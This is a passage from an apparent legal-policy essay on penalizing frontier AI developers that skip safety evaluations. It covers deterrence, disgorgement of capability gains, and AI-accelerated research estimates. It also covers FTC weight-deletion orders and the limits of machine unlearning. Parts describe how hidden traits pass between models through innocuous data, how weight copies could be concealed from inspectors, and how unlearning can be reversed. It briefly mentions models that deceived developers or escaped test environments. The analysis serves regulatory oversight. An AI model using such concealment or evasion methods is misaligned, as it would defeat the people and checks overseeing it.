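Very large sanctions can also remove the incentive to avoid worse violations. Stigler observed that a thief who would lose a hand for stealing $5 may as well steal $5,000. He called the missing incentive marginal deterrence. A flat penalty has this defect, since a developer that owes $1 million for releasing one week early owes nothing more for releasing six weeks early. A gain-based sanction avoids it, at least with respect to how early the developer releases. In the invented example, every extra week earns the developer $100 million and adds $400 million to what it would owe.

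But the sanction doesn't rise with the danger. A developer that saves six weeks by skipping a test of whether its model helps with biological weapons owes the same as one that saves six weeks by skipping a test for much milder misuse. Regulators could add an amount for seriousness, as the EPA does in its pollution penalties. That stops working when the penalty for the lesser breach would already take everything the company has, because it can't pay more for the worse one. Polinsky and Shavell show that it can then be better to reduce the penalty for the lesser offence, even though more people will commit it.

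So far we have treated the developer as a single decision-maker, but the people inside a company have their own incentives. Suppose the sanction is $2.4 billion, so that the breach is worth nothing to the company on average, and an executive will receive a $2 million bonus if the model launches on schedule. The shareholders bear the risk of the sanction, while the executive keeps the bonus and may have left by the time the case is over. The company can cut pay or dismiss people, but it can't take more from employees than they have. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a firm that can't punish its staff severely enough to stop them from rigging bids. They conclude that criminal liability for individuals, including prison, may be worthwhile even when the company could pay the whole fine.

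### Evidence on whether sanctions deter companies

The evidence that sanctions deter companies is weaker than the formula might suggest. In *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014) reviewed research on laws, punishments, inspections and other official measures against corporate crime. They searched 41 databases and other sources and found 265 eligible studies, ranging from experiments with hypothetical scenarios to statistical analyses of official records.

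The reviewers sorted the results by the type of measure, by whether a study looked at individuals, companies or geographical areas, and by whether it compared cases at one time or followed them over a longer period. They could calculate an average effect for 19 of the 40 possible categories. Most of these averages pointed towards deterrence but were not statistically significant, and some pointed the other way. Laws had a modest deterrent effect on companies, but only in studies that compared cases at one time, which are weak evidence because places with stricter laws may differ in other ways. Results for punitive sanctions, for which there was much more data, also tended towards deterrence, but few were significant. Studies without experiments or statistical controls were more likely to find that a measure worked, which is a reason to discount the positive results somewhat.

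Two years later, the same researchers published a narrower analysis, *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), which combined 80 effect sizes from 58 studies. Among measures used on their own, only regulatory policy significantly deterred companies, and the result did not hold across all types of study. The 2014 review had defined regulatory policy to include inspections and the enforcing agency's resources, both of which affect the chance of detection. This weakly supports the view that p matters at least as much as S. In a published comment, *In Search of Donald Campbell* (2016), the criminologist John Braithwaite praised the team's diligence and said scholars would be surprised by how many useful studies it had found, but he accepted that most of the tests were limited in what they could show.

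The penalties that companies faced were probably too small to test the formula, so these disappointing results don't refute it. Polinsky and Shavell's survey cites a 1989 study by Cohen in which monetary sanctions on corporations averaged 33 percent of the harm they had done. Cohen left out restitution, civil penalties and private lawsuits, so the companies paid more in total. Still, at a detection probability of 25 percent, the expected sanction would be about 8 percent of the harm, and a company would break the rule for any gain larger than that. Becker's model predicts that such penalties deter little, and studying them reveals little about how a company would respond to a penalty of four times its gain.

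## What a developer gains in capability by breaking a safety rule

The invented example values the developer's capability gain at a single figure, $600 million. To take that gain away, a court would have to know what it consists of, and much of it would never appear in the developer's accounts.

### The parts of the gain

The head start is the easiest gain to see. If the developer had planned six weeks of testing before the release, comparing the plan with the actual release date shows how much time it saved.

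A developer can also keep an ability by leaving out a safeguard that would have restricted it. For example, OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex sent some high-risk traffic to a weaker model, so a version without them would have served the affected customers better. This gain lasts as long as the safeguard is missing.

The weights are easy to find, but they belong to the gain only if the developer would not have had them without the breach. By running the model, researchers also learn which training methods worked and where the model fails, and they carry that know-how in their heads. The model also writes code and generates data for training other models. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said that its model Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code going into its production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*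 (2026). The know-how, code and data all help the developer build successor models, which may hold the most valuable part of the gain.

An early lead also attracts customers, investors and staff. Of these gains, customer revenue looks most like the ticket money in the cave case. Hiring and investment are harder to attribute to the lead, because a researcher who joins the month after a release may have been planning to join anyway.

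The table applies the four conditions of ordinary disgorgement to each part.

| Part of the gain | Can a court identify it? | Can it measure it? | Can it separate it from lawful work? | Can it make the developer hand it over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head start | Yes | In weeks, yes; in dollars, roughly | Usually | No |
| Ability kept by leaving out a safeguard | Yes | Yes, by testing both versions | Usually | No, but it can order the safeguard |
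| Weights | Yes | Roughly | Only if the breach was in the training | Not safely, but it can order deletion |
| Know-how | Partly | No | No | No |
| Data and code | Yes, with good logs | Roughly | Partly | It can order deletion of the files |
| Successor models | Yes | Within a wide range | Rarely | Only by taking lawful work too |
| Revenue | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Staff and capital | Partly | Roughly | Rarely | Only as money |

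Revenue comes closest to meeting all four conditions, but a court would still have to exclude sales to customers who would have bought the model six weeks later.

### Why knowledge is harder to take back than money

A developer that pays $600 million loses the money, but one that hands over a training method still knows it, and someone else now knows it too.

Evidence of what a developer has learned can also help its rivals. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied the pace of research inside Anthropic in autumn 2026. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". A court would face the same problem. To prove what a developer learned from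 six weeks of unlawful use, a regulator would have to describe it, and a description precise enough for the court to put a value on that knowledge might help every rival that read the judgment. Courts can seal evidence, as they do with trade secrets, but then outsiders can't check the valuation.

Knowledge also leads to more knowledge. Money grows too when invested, but a court can account for that by adding interest, much as the EPA's BEN model adds a return on the money a polluter kept. There is no market rate for learning six weeks early that a training method works. The discovery might save a month of failed experiments, or it might be worthless because the next model uses a different method.

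Researchers can't forget what they have learned, so a court could at most forbid the company from using a particular method. The court would struggle to tell whether a later idea came from that method. Some researchers will also leave for other companies, which the order wouldn't bind.

### The baseline problem

The gain is the difference between what the developer has and what it would have had if it had complied. In the invented example, the developer would have released the same model six weeks later, so it gained only six weeks from the breach. If the model is worth $5 billion to the developer over its commercial life, also an invented figure, a court that treated the whole model as the gain would take more than eight times what the developer gained from the breach.

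Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *The Deletion Remedy*, makes a similar objection to the FTC's orders to delete models built with unlawful data. These orders cover anything that came "in whole or in part" from the data, which Wilf-Townsend calls a "no bad bytes" rule. A company could have to destroy a model even if the unlawful data was a tiny share of the training set and added nothing to the model's value. Ordinary disgorgement, which is limited to the gain from the wrong, would not allow that. Deterrence may still justify taking more than the gain, but that is an argument for a multiplier, which a court could apply openly instead of letting the size of the sanction depend on the model's value.

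The baseline changes if the developer broke the rule while making the model. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (Lee, 2025) separates deletion orders that respond to a wrong in a model's creation from those that respond to a wrong in its use. Suppose a rule forbids a large training run until the developer has secured its computers against theft, and the developer trains anyway. If it had complied, it would not have the weights yet, so they are part of the gain. If a developer trains lawfully but skips the evaluation before release, only the early use is wrongful. Even for a breach in training, Lee points out that the baseline need not be having no model. The developer might otherwise have spent two months on security and then trained the same model, so its gain would be two months.

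The gain from a breach also depends on what the rule covers. If a rule requires an evaluation only before release, the developer may lawfully use the untested model for research in the meantime, and what its researchers learn from that use is not a gain from the breach. A court could take away the research gain only under a rule that also covers internal use, such as a developer's promise in its own safety framework to test a model before anyone uses it.

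The parties could also dispute how the developer would have complied. With more testers, it might have finished the evaluation in four weeks, which would reduce the gain to $400 million. The developer has an incentive to claim this afterwards. Since the Restatement counts remaining uncertainty against the wrongdoer, a court could reasonably hold the developer to the schedule in its own plans unless the developer had good evidence of a faster one.

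### How much models speed up the making of their successors

The value of early internal use depends largely on how much a new model helps to build the next one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks can't show this, so the evidence has to come from inside AI companies. Anthropic published some of its own figures in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development and collaborates on more than 90 percent, but isn't fully autonomous in any part the company measured.

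*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic measured AI's role in its research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July, and grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task. A separate Claude model then graded the work on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works alone. At AL4, the AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise.

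The 26 percent figure measures the share of tasks that Claude leads, which is only weak evidence of faster development. Claude could lead a quarter of the tasks without the next model arriving any sooner, if other tasks were holding it up. Claude models also did the grading, and their errors could affect the figure. If those errors stayed about the same, the rise from less than 1 percent in February is probably more reliable than the level.

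*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured something narrower but compared it directly with human performance. Jaffe and Sherburn gave AI models eight research problems, such as selecting training data, and tested how well the models designed experiments and interpreted the results. A separate AI agent wrote the code and ran the experiments so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one high-end chip. They recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt as the standard.

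The main measure compares the computing time an expert and a model need to reach the same result. If the expert needs 20 hours and the model needs 10, the model scores 2. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, scored 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The leading models' scores doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and have doubled about every three months since. But the quality of the final results, regardless of computing time, doubled every 14.6 months throughout.

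TasteVal does not test the choice of which problem to work on, and its problems come with a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four of them, the performance of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few problems the drop was not statistically significant. They also examined 540 of the models' final submissions and found no components new to the research literature, and the human submissions had none either.

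METR's study is the closest evidence for the effect on overall progress. Its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main result, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its pace between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration, which would mean that AI alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate falls from 2 to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models.

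Some other estimates look higher because they measure researchers' output rather than overall progress. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024 to calculate that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's output, assuming the code was of similar quality. Others at METR disagree. Even if Kwa is right, overall progress may not have doubled, because experiments still need compute. The safety group Redwood Research guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that researchers would have to work about five times as fast to double overall progress. Anthropic thought they would have to work much faster than that. According to Benzinga, the company said in August 2026 that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast.

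### What happens to a six-week head start

Suppose a rule forbids a developer from using a new model internally until a six-week evaluation is over. A developer that complies works on the successor with its old model during those six weeks, while one that breaks the rule switches to the new model at once. Let s be the pace of research with the new model divided by the pace with the old one, and let W > 6 be the number of weeks the successor would take at the old pace.

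The developer that complies needs 6 + (W − 6)/s weeks, and the one that breaks the rule needs W/s. The difference is

6 − 6/s = 6(1 − 1/s)

so the successor arrives 6(1 − 1/s) weeks sooner, however long it takes to build. If the new model doubles the pace of research, the developer gets the successor three weeks early. The six-week head start has shrunk by half, because the developer would have kept working during the evaluation anyway.

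Other assumptions give different results.

| Assumption | Head start on the successor |
|---|---|
| The next training run has to wait for chips that arrive on a fixed date | None |
| Research continues during the evaluation; the new model makes it 1.1 times as fast | About half a week |
| The same, but 1.4 times as fast | 1.7 weeks |
| The same, but twice as fast | 3 weeks |
| All work on the successor would have stopped until the evaluation was over | 6 weeks |
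| Work would have stopped, and early revenue also buys chips and staff that make research 10 percent faster for a year | About 11 weeks by the end of the year |

METR's estimate of a doubling compares Anthropic's recent pace with that of an earlier period, and several models contributed to the change, so it doesn't mean that s is 2. If four models had contributed equally to a speed-up of 1.8, each would have made research about 1.16 times as fast. Skipping one six-week evaluation would then bring the successor forward by less than a week. On current evidence, one early start on internal use therefore probably compounds much less than talk of AI building AI might suggest. The larger danger is a head start that brings in money and chips, because those can raise the pace for a long time.

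That could change quickly. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concludes in *When AI Builds AI* that extreme scenarios of runaway progress may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

A six-week head start is also worth more capability when progress is faster. If progress doubles in speed, six weeks contain what used to be 12 weeks of progress. On TasteVal's recent trend, a developer six weeks ahead would have a model about 1.4 times as efficient with experimental compute. On the trend for final results, the model's results would be only about 7 percent better. The regulator's expert would presumably prefer to measure efficiency, and the developer's expert would prefer to measure final results.

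The sanction needed depends heavily on which assumption is used. Suppose the $600 million covers only the first release, and each week of head start on the successor is worth another $100 million. If the successor arrives three weeks early, the total gain is $900 million, which uses up the 50 percent margin for error discussed above. If it arrives six weeks early, the gain is $1.2 billion, and even a sanction of $3.6 billion would leave the developer an expected profit of $300 million.

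The capability a developer gains is separate from its lead over rivals. Rivals may catch up by hiring its staff or by distillation, which means training their own models on the outputs of its released model. That would shrink the developer's commercial advantage, but the developer would keep all the capability it gained.

### Four hard cases

If the model would have passed the evaluation that the developer skipped, the gain is the six weeks, or $600 million, as under Stevens's argument in *Snepp*. A court could check by having someone test the released version afterwards, if the developer had kept a copy. If the model would have failed and needed ten more weeks of work on safeguards, the gain is 16 weeks, or $1.6 billion. The developer didn't know the result when it skipped the test. With an assumed 10 percent chance of failure, skipping it was worth seven weeks on average, or $700 million,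 so a court that assumed every model would have passed would charge too little.

A developer can also make a model stronger by leaving out a safeguard, because safeguards can remove useful abilities along with dangerous ones. Two Anthropic models, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, refused one of the eight research problems in Jaffe and Sherburn's TasteVal, presumably because of their safety training. If the missing safeguard is a filter outside the model, a court can remove the extra ability from the product by ordering the developer to install the filter. But if the developer should have kept dangerous material out of the training data, the ability is in the weights, and the developer may have to retrain the model. The gain can also be very small compared with the danger. Few honest customers want help with biological weapons, so a developer that leaves out a safeguard against giving it may gain little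 beyond the time and money it saved.

An unreleased model brings in no sales. If a rule covered its internal use, the gain from breaking it would be in the successor and in what the researchers learned. The company's records could show what the model worked on. At Anthropic, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, and KSL reports that the company screens every action before an agent carries it out. But such records can't show when the successor would have arrived without the model's help. At the assumed $100 million for each week saved, a speed-up of between 1.1 and 2 times gives a gain of anywhere from about $55 million to $300 million.

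Outsiders with unusually good access have struggled to narrow this range. METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration ran from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A court would have more power to demand documents, but the developer would have a reason to make the gain look small.

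A developer that breaks a rule by publishing a model's weights gives the capability to everyone. It may gain users, staff and a better reputation, but it can't charge much for a model that anyone can run for free. A sanction based on its gain could therefore be close to zero even if the model is very dangerous. Other companies may have innocently built products on the weights, and Lee warns that deletion can burden such parties while having little effect on the wrongdoer. An order against the developer would also leave all the other copies in use. For this breach, a penalty based on the expected harm makes more sense than disgorgement, even though the harm is hard to estimate.

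## Weight deletion

A weight deletion order requires a developer to destroy a model's weights, and broader orders also cover models derived from it. A court can order this without working out what the developer gained. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has obtained orders of this kind since 2019, mostly against companies that had misused personal data.

### The FTC's deletion orders

Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, used a Facebook app to collect profile information on more than 50 million people. As Lee recounts, the app told users it would not collect identifiable information, but it collected their Facebook IDs, and the company reportedly used the data to profile voters. The FTC's *Final Order* of November 2019 gave the company ten days to destroy the data and everything derived from it, "including any algorithms or equations". The company had already gone out of business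 and didn't contest the case, so the order can't have hurt it much.

The FTC alleged that Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, had switched on face recognition for most users without asking them and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. Under a 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete those people's photos and the models it had developed from its users' uploads. A year later, the FTC acted against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, whose Kurbo app tracked the weight and meals of children as young as eight. According to the FTC (2022), the company collected the children's information without their parents' permission. It had to destroy that information and any algorithms derived from it, and pay $1.5 million.

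The FTC has not consistently required companies to delete what they derived from misused data. On 31 May 2023 it announced cases against Amazon and against Ring, Amazon's home-camera subsidiary. Ring had let employees and contractors watch customers' private videos, and the FTC required it to delete its early videos and any work products derived from them. The FTC alleged that Amazon kept children's voice recordings indefinitely unless a parent asked for their deletion, failed even then to delete all the transcripts, and used unlawfully kept data to improve its Alexa voice assistant. It announced a $25 million penalty, the deletion of certain recordings and a ban on using such data for training. But Wilf-Townsend confirms from the order that Amazon could keep the models it had already improved.

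The case against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, widened the use of deletion orders. Rite Aid used face recognition from two outside vendors to spot suspected shoplifters, and the FTC alleged that it had done too little to prevent false matches. In one incident, staff stopped a Black woman after the system matched her to an entry for "a white lady with blonde hair". The FTC required Rite Aid to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and to direct third parties to do the same. Lee points out that this was the first deletion order in which the FTC had not alleged that anyone collected the data illegally. The only algorithms the order covered were those developed from the images, so it didn't necessarily reach the vendors' systems that had produced the false matches.

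In April 2026 the face-recognition company Clarifai said it had deleted models trained on OkCupid user photos, although the announced terms of the FTC's settlement over those photos don't require anyone to delete a model. OkCupid, a dating site whose founders had invested in Clarifai, gave the company nearly three million of the photos in 2014. The settlement, announced in March 2026, forbids OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas to misrepresent their privacy practices. The FTC did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing, but Clarifai certified to the agency on 7 April that it had deleted the photos. Nine days later it told Representative Lori Trahan's office that it had also deleted the models it had trained on them, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026). Trahan called this "a step in the right direction" but said the FTC should never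 have settled for less.

Cambridge Analytica did not oppose its order and the other companies settled, so no judge in these cases had to decide when deletion is lawful. When Wilf-Townsend wrote in 2025, no court had ruled on the remedy. FTC officials have called it "algorithmic disgorgement", but in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court held that the main statute the agency used for court orders doesn't allow it to take back money. Wilf-Townsend argues that deletion survives that ruling because it only stops future use of a model and collects no money. On that reasoning, deletion is not really disgorgement. In a review of both articles for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, Margot Kaminski suggests that FTC commissioners may have been building a replacement for the powers they were losing.

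### How far the loss can exceed the wrong

Wilf-Townsend accepts that most of the early orders were reasonable. Cambridge Analytica and Everalbum had specialised models that probably got most of their value from the unlawful data. Deletion is harder to justify for large general-purpose models. Shakespeare's complete works are about 1.18 million tokens (words or pieces of words), or 0.000009 percent of the 13 trillion tokens on which OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4. If using them had been unlawful, the FTC's usual wording would have required OpenAI to destroy the whole model, even though customers who use it to write code or translate documents would hardly notice if Shakespeare were missing. The wording would require the same for a single 500-word blog post.

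Someone with a weak claim to a few pages of training data could also use the threat of deletion to demand a large payment from a company that can't risk losing its main product. The FTC might use such power with restraint, but private litigants have less reason to. In its copyright suit against OpenAI, the New York Times asked for the destruction of all GPT models that incorporate its articles.

Wilf-Townsend proposes that a judge begin with a rough estimate of how much of the model's value came from the unlawful data. If most of it did, deletion would usually be appropriate. Otherwise the judge would consider whether the company knew it was breaking the law and whether keeping the model would do more harm than destroying it, including harm to the public. The judge would also look for a narrower order that would work, such as a filter on the model's outputs. The proposal is based on the law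 on buildings that extend over a boundary. Courts usually let the building stand and make the builder pay for the strip of land if the intrusion is small, removal would be expensive and the builder didn't know about the intrusion.

Kaminski objects that estimating the value of the data brings back the problem that deletion was supposed to avoid. The objection is fair when the data matter a moderate amount, but a judge could see without a formal valuation that one blog post contributed almost nothing to GPT-4.

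The main argument for deletion despite these problems is deterrence. A company that collects data unlawfully usually does so to build something, and an order to delete only the data lets it keep the product. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, made this complaint in 2019, when Google paid a fine for collecting children's data on YouTube but kept the algorithm it had improved with that data. Another commissioner, Rebecca Slaughter, said that deletion should show companies that illegal data collection was "not worth it". Wilf-Townsend concedes that regulators struggle to set fines high enough to deter very profitable companies, and that a fine for past conduct gives a company no reason to stop using the model.

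Deletion doesn't reliably deter either, because its cost to the developer depends on the model's value when the order arrives and on how quickly the developer can replace the model. The invented example already assumes that the model is worth $5 billion over its commercial life. Suppose also that a second training run would cost $300 million and that each week without the model would cost the developer $100 million. The sanction still has to reach $2.4 billion to remove the expected gain.

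| Situation when the order arrives | Cost of deletion | Expected cost at 25 percent | Expected profit from the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A successor has replaced the model, and the order doesn't cover the successor | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | About $600 million |
| The developer can rebuild the model in 10 weeks | $1.3 billion | $325 million | $275 million |
| The developer can rebuild it in 21 weeks | $2.4 billion | $600 million | Nothing |
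| The developer can't rebuild it, and all $5 billion is still to come | $5 billion | $1.25 billion | A loss of $650 million |

The top row is a serious possibility. Ring's order came in 2023 and covered videos from before March 2018. Clarifai deleted its models 12 years after it received the photos. A frontier developer may replace its best model within months, so an order that took even a year could arrive when the model was nearly worthless. The developer would have spent that year using the model to build its successor.

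Like a flat penalty, deletion imposes the same loss whether the developer released one week early or six. If the courts could move fast enough, deletion might deter very strongly, but the threatened loss would have no fixed relation to the gain.

### When no one has stolen any data

A developer that trains a model lawfully but skips the evaluation before release does not meet Wilf-Townsend's main condition for deletion, because the breach saved it six weeks but contributed none of the model's value. His other factors are less favourable to the developer, since it may have broken the rule knowingly. But there is also an obvious narrower order, which is to take the model off the market and run the evaluation.

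The comparison with tainted data is stronger if a rule forbade the training run itself, because the weights are then a product of the breach. Even then, deletion may take away more than the developer gained from the breach if the developer could soon have trained the same model lawfully.

Lee offers another justification by distinguishing wrongs in a model's creation from wrongs in its use. Lee argues, in a passage Kaminski quotes, that these call for "two distinct remedies that happen to share the same mechanics". Deletion for harmful use resembles a product recall, which is meant to keep a dangerous product away from the public. A car maker may have to recall a model with faulty brakes even if it broke no rule in designing them. Regulators also have milder options, from warning labels and minor repairs to refunds and an end to production, so they needn't destroy a useful product over a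 fixable defect.

The recall argument fits a safety breach better than the disgorgement argument. Suppose a developer is caught skipping an evaluation, and an independent tester then runs it. If the model passes, there is no hazard to justify a recall, and the developer should lose the value of its head start by some means other than deletion. If the model fails, the regulator should ask whether a safeguard would make it safe enough. Destroying the weights makes most sense when no adequate safeguard exists and the weights are dangerous to keep, for example because a thief could use them to build weapons.

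On this view, a model is deleted because it is dangerous, not because its developer skipped an evaluation. A developer that ran every required test and then discovered the same danger would have to delete its model too. That is good for safety, but it adds little deterrence against skipping tests, because a dishonest developer loses its model only where an honest one would have lost it as well. The extra deterrence has to come from another sanction or from deleting safe models as punishment. Deleting a safe model would destroy something useful to the public, whereas a penalty of $2.4 billion would punish the company while leaving the model in use and putting the money in the Treasury.

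Punitive deletion may still be justified against a developer that can't pay a fine, or that treats every fine as a cost of doing business. Wilf-Townsend's culpability factor allows this when a company has broken the law repeatedly and knowingly. But a legislature would have to authorise it as a penalty, because it takes away far more than the developer gained by breaking the rules.

### Finding every copy

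The Cambridge Analytica order gave the company ten days to send the FTC a sworn list of the names, addresses and phone numbers of everyone with whom it had shared the data. Under a similar order, a frontier developer would have to list more. Its weights may sit on thousands of machines in several data centres, some of which belong to cloud companies. It will also have backups, copies saved at earlier stages of training, compressed versions that run more cheaply, and modified versions that researchers made for experiments. Outside testers and large customers may have copies too.

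A deletion order binds the developer but usually not anyone outside the case. Rite Aid had to tell third parties to delete, and Lee notes that it is unclear what would happen if they refused. A regulator could avoid some of this trouble by requiring developers in advance to put a deletion clause in every contract under which weights leave the company. Such a clause would not help once the developer had published the weights. For example, Wilf-Townsend notes that an order against Meta would not reach the millions of copies of LLaMA that other people hold.

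Even for the developer's own copies, an order must specify what happens when deletion is difficult. Ring had to delete its affected models "unless such deletion is technically infeasible". A developer could invoke a similar exception for old backup tapes that mix the weights with unrelated files, so a court would do better to require the developer to explain each exception and secure the copy it covers.

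### Tracing the descendants

The developer will have made other models from the deleted one, some by fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller set of data for a particular purpose) and others by distillation (training a new model on its outputs). The deleted model may also have written code for the next one, filtered its training data or graded its answers.

The FTC's phrase "in whole or in part" would cover nearly all of this. At a company where AI writes most of the code, it could cover every later model. Wilf-Townsend's proportionality test works better here than for the original weights. A fine-tuned version gets nearly all of its ability from its parent, so it should be deleted too. A successor trained from scratch with some help from the old model gets most of its ability from lawful work, so the court should instead make the developer pay for that help, if its value can be estimated.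 Distilled models fall in between. A small model trained entirely on the old one's answers is close to a copy, but those answers may be only a tiny part of a large model's training data.

The court would need records to tell these cases apart, and the developer keeps the records. Inspecting the training data may not be enough. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues used a model with a preference for owls to generate lists of numbers, then trained a second model on those lists. The second model developed the same preference, though the numbers had no visible connection with owls. The effect appeared only when both models started from the same base model or closely matched ones, as models within a single company often do. A developer could therefore give the court a training set that looks harmless but has passed on something from the deleted model to a new one.

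### Proving that the weights are gone

Cambridge Analytica had 30 days to confirm the deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms* reports that Everalbum had to file a compliance report after one year, which the FTC agreed to make public after an advocacy group asked. For Clarifai, the only public evidence of deletion is the company's own statement. All three arrangements rely on the company to tell the truth about its own files.

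That may be enough for a photo app, but it is a weak check on a frontier developer with a model worth billions, because a copy is small and easy to hide. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. An inspector can confirm that particular files are gone but can't confirm that no one made another copy.

Some measures would make cheating harder. If the developer had kept its weights encrypted from the start, destroying the keys would make every encrypted copy unreadable, including forgotten backups, but any unencrypted copy would still work. An inspector could search storage systems for the digital fingerprint of each known file, but changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. Access logs might show who had downloaded the weights, and a reward for informants could make it risky to involve many employees in hiding the weights.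 Requiring named executives to sign the sworn statement would put some of the risk on them rather than on shareholders.

Using a hidden model is harder to conceal than keeping one. A developer needs thousands of chips to serve it to millions of customers, and outsiders can examine the product. Internal use is much harder to detect, especially if researchers only use the hidden model to produce training data for a new one.

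The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would have a government agency supervise destruction. Supervision is clearly better than a sworn statement, since officials could inspect the systems before and after and question the staff who ran them. Officials could still miss a copy that no one disclosed.

### What survives

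A deletion order that works perfectly still leaves the developer with its training code, its data and everything its staff learned, including which settings worked and which experiments failed. A second run should therefore be cheaper than the first. It may even produce a better model, because the developer can use methods it discovered after the original run.

Suppose the developer in the invented example had spent $1 billion on its model, with $700 million going to experiments and failed attempts and $300 million to the final run. To replace the deleted model, it would have to pay the $300 million again, but it wouldn't have to repeat the experiments. A court could also order the developer to delete the training code and data, but much of that material belongs to lawful projects too, and the engineers could rewrite much of it from memory.

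A second training run takes time, and for a developer in a close race the delay may hurt more than the expense. But the developer can shorten the delay by buying or borrowing more chips. To guarantee the delay, the court would have to forbid retraining for a period, and most of the effect would then come from that restriction rather than from the deletion.

### Why a court can't just remove the dangerous abilities

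Destroying a whole model seems wasteful if only part of it is objectionable. An alternative is machine unlearning, a set of methods for changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2024) explains why policymakers shouldn't expect too much from it. The paper distinguishes between removing information from a model's weights and suppressing it in the outputs. A model that refuses to answer may still hold the information. Even a model that has lost a document may infer its content from other things it learned, just as a chemist might use general chemistry to reconstruct a recipe they had never read.

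Wilf-Townsend cites a 2024 comparison of unlearning methods, which found that they generally failed to prevent leaks of private information and could damage the model's other abilities. Che, Casper and colleagues, in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), found that they could undo leading methods for unlearning dangerous knowledge within 16 steps of further training, a trivial amount of work for a frontier developer. A court that accepted unlearning instead of deletion would leave the developer with an ability it could quickly restore.

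More durable methods are closer to building a new model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text about biological threats out of the training data before training models with 6.9 billion weights. The filtering caused no observed loss of unrelated abilities, and the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on the missing subject. They could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt. This is good evidence for filtering data before training, but a court could apply the method to an existing model only by ordering the developer to retrain it from scratch.

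*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Bruce Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) describes a partial shortcut. The researchers suppressed an ability in one model, then trained a damaged copy of it to imitate the suppressed version's outputs. The result resisted relearning about as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, and took 60 to 80 percent of the compute. If the method worked at the scale of the assumed $300 million run, that run would still cost $180 million to $240 million.

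Unlearning also doesn't address what developers gain from most safety breaches. If a developer left dangerous material in its training data, the court can identify an ability to remove, but a developer that skipped an evaluation gained time. Making the model forget facts would not take back those six weeks.

### The costs, and sealed storage as an alternative

Deleting a widely used model interrupts everyone who relies on it. A hospital may have tested its software with that particular model, and a small company may have built its only product on it. Lee's concern about innocent third parties is strongest here, because the developer can often move to its next model more easily than its customers can. A court could give customers a few weeks to switch and take the developer's profits from that period, provided the model was safe enough to leave running.

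Deletion also destroys evidence, including the copy a tester would need to determine whether the model would have passed the skipped evaluation. The experimental models behind the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face would be important evidence in California's case against OpenAI. Deleting them before trial could protect the public, but it could just as easily help OpenAI's defense. The Cambridge Analytica order addressed a smaller version of this problem by letting the company delay destroying material for as long as a government agency asked it to keep it. The order also had separate terms for data that the British privacy regulator already held.

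Deleting the weights would also deprive safety researchers of material. Models that have deceived their developers or broken out of a test environment are rare. Researchers may want to examine such a model's internals years later with better tools, or check whether a new test would have caught the problem. Logs and reports can preserve some of the evidence, but researchers can't run new experiments on a deleted model.

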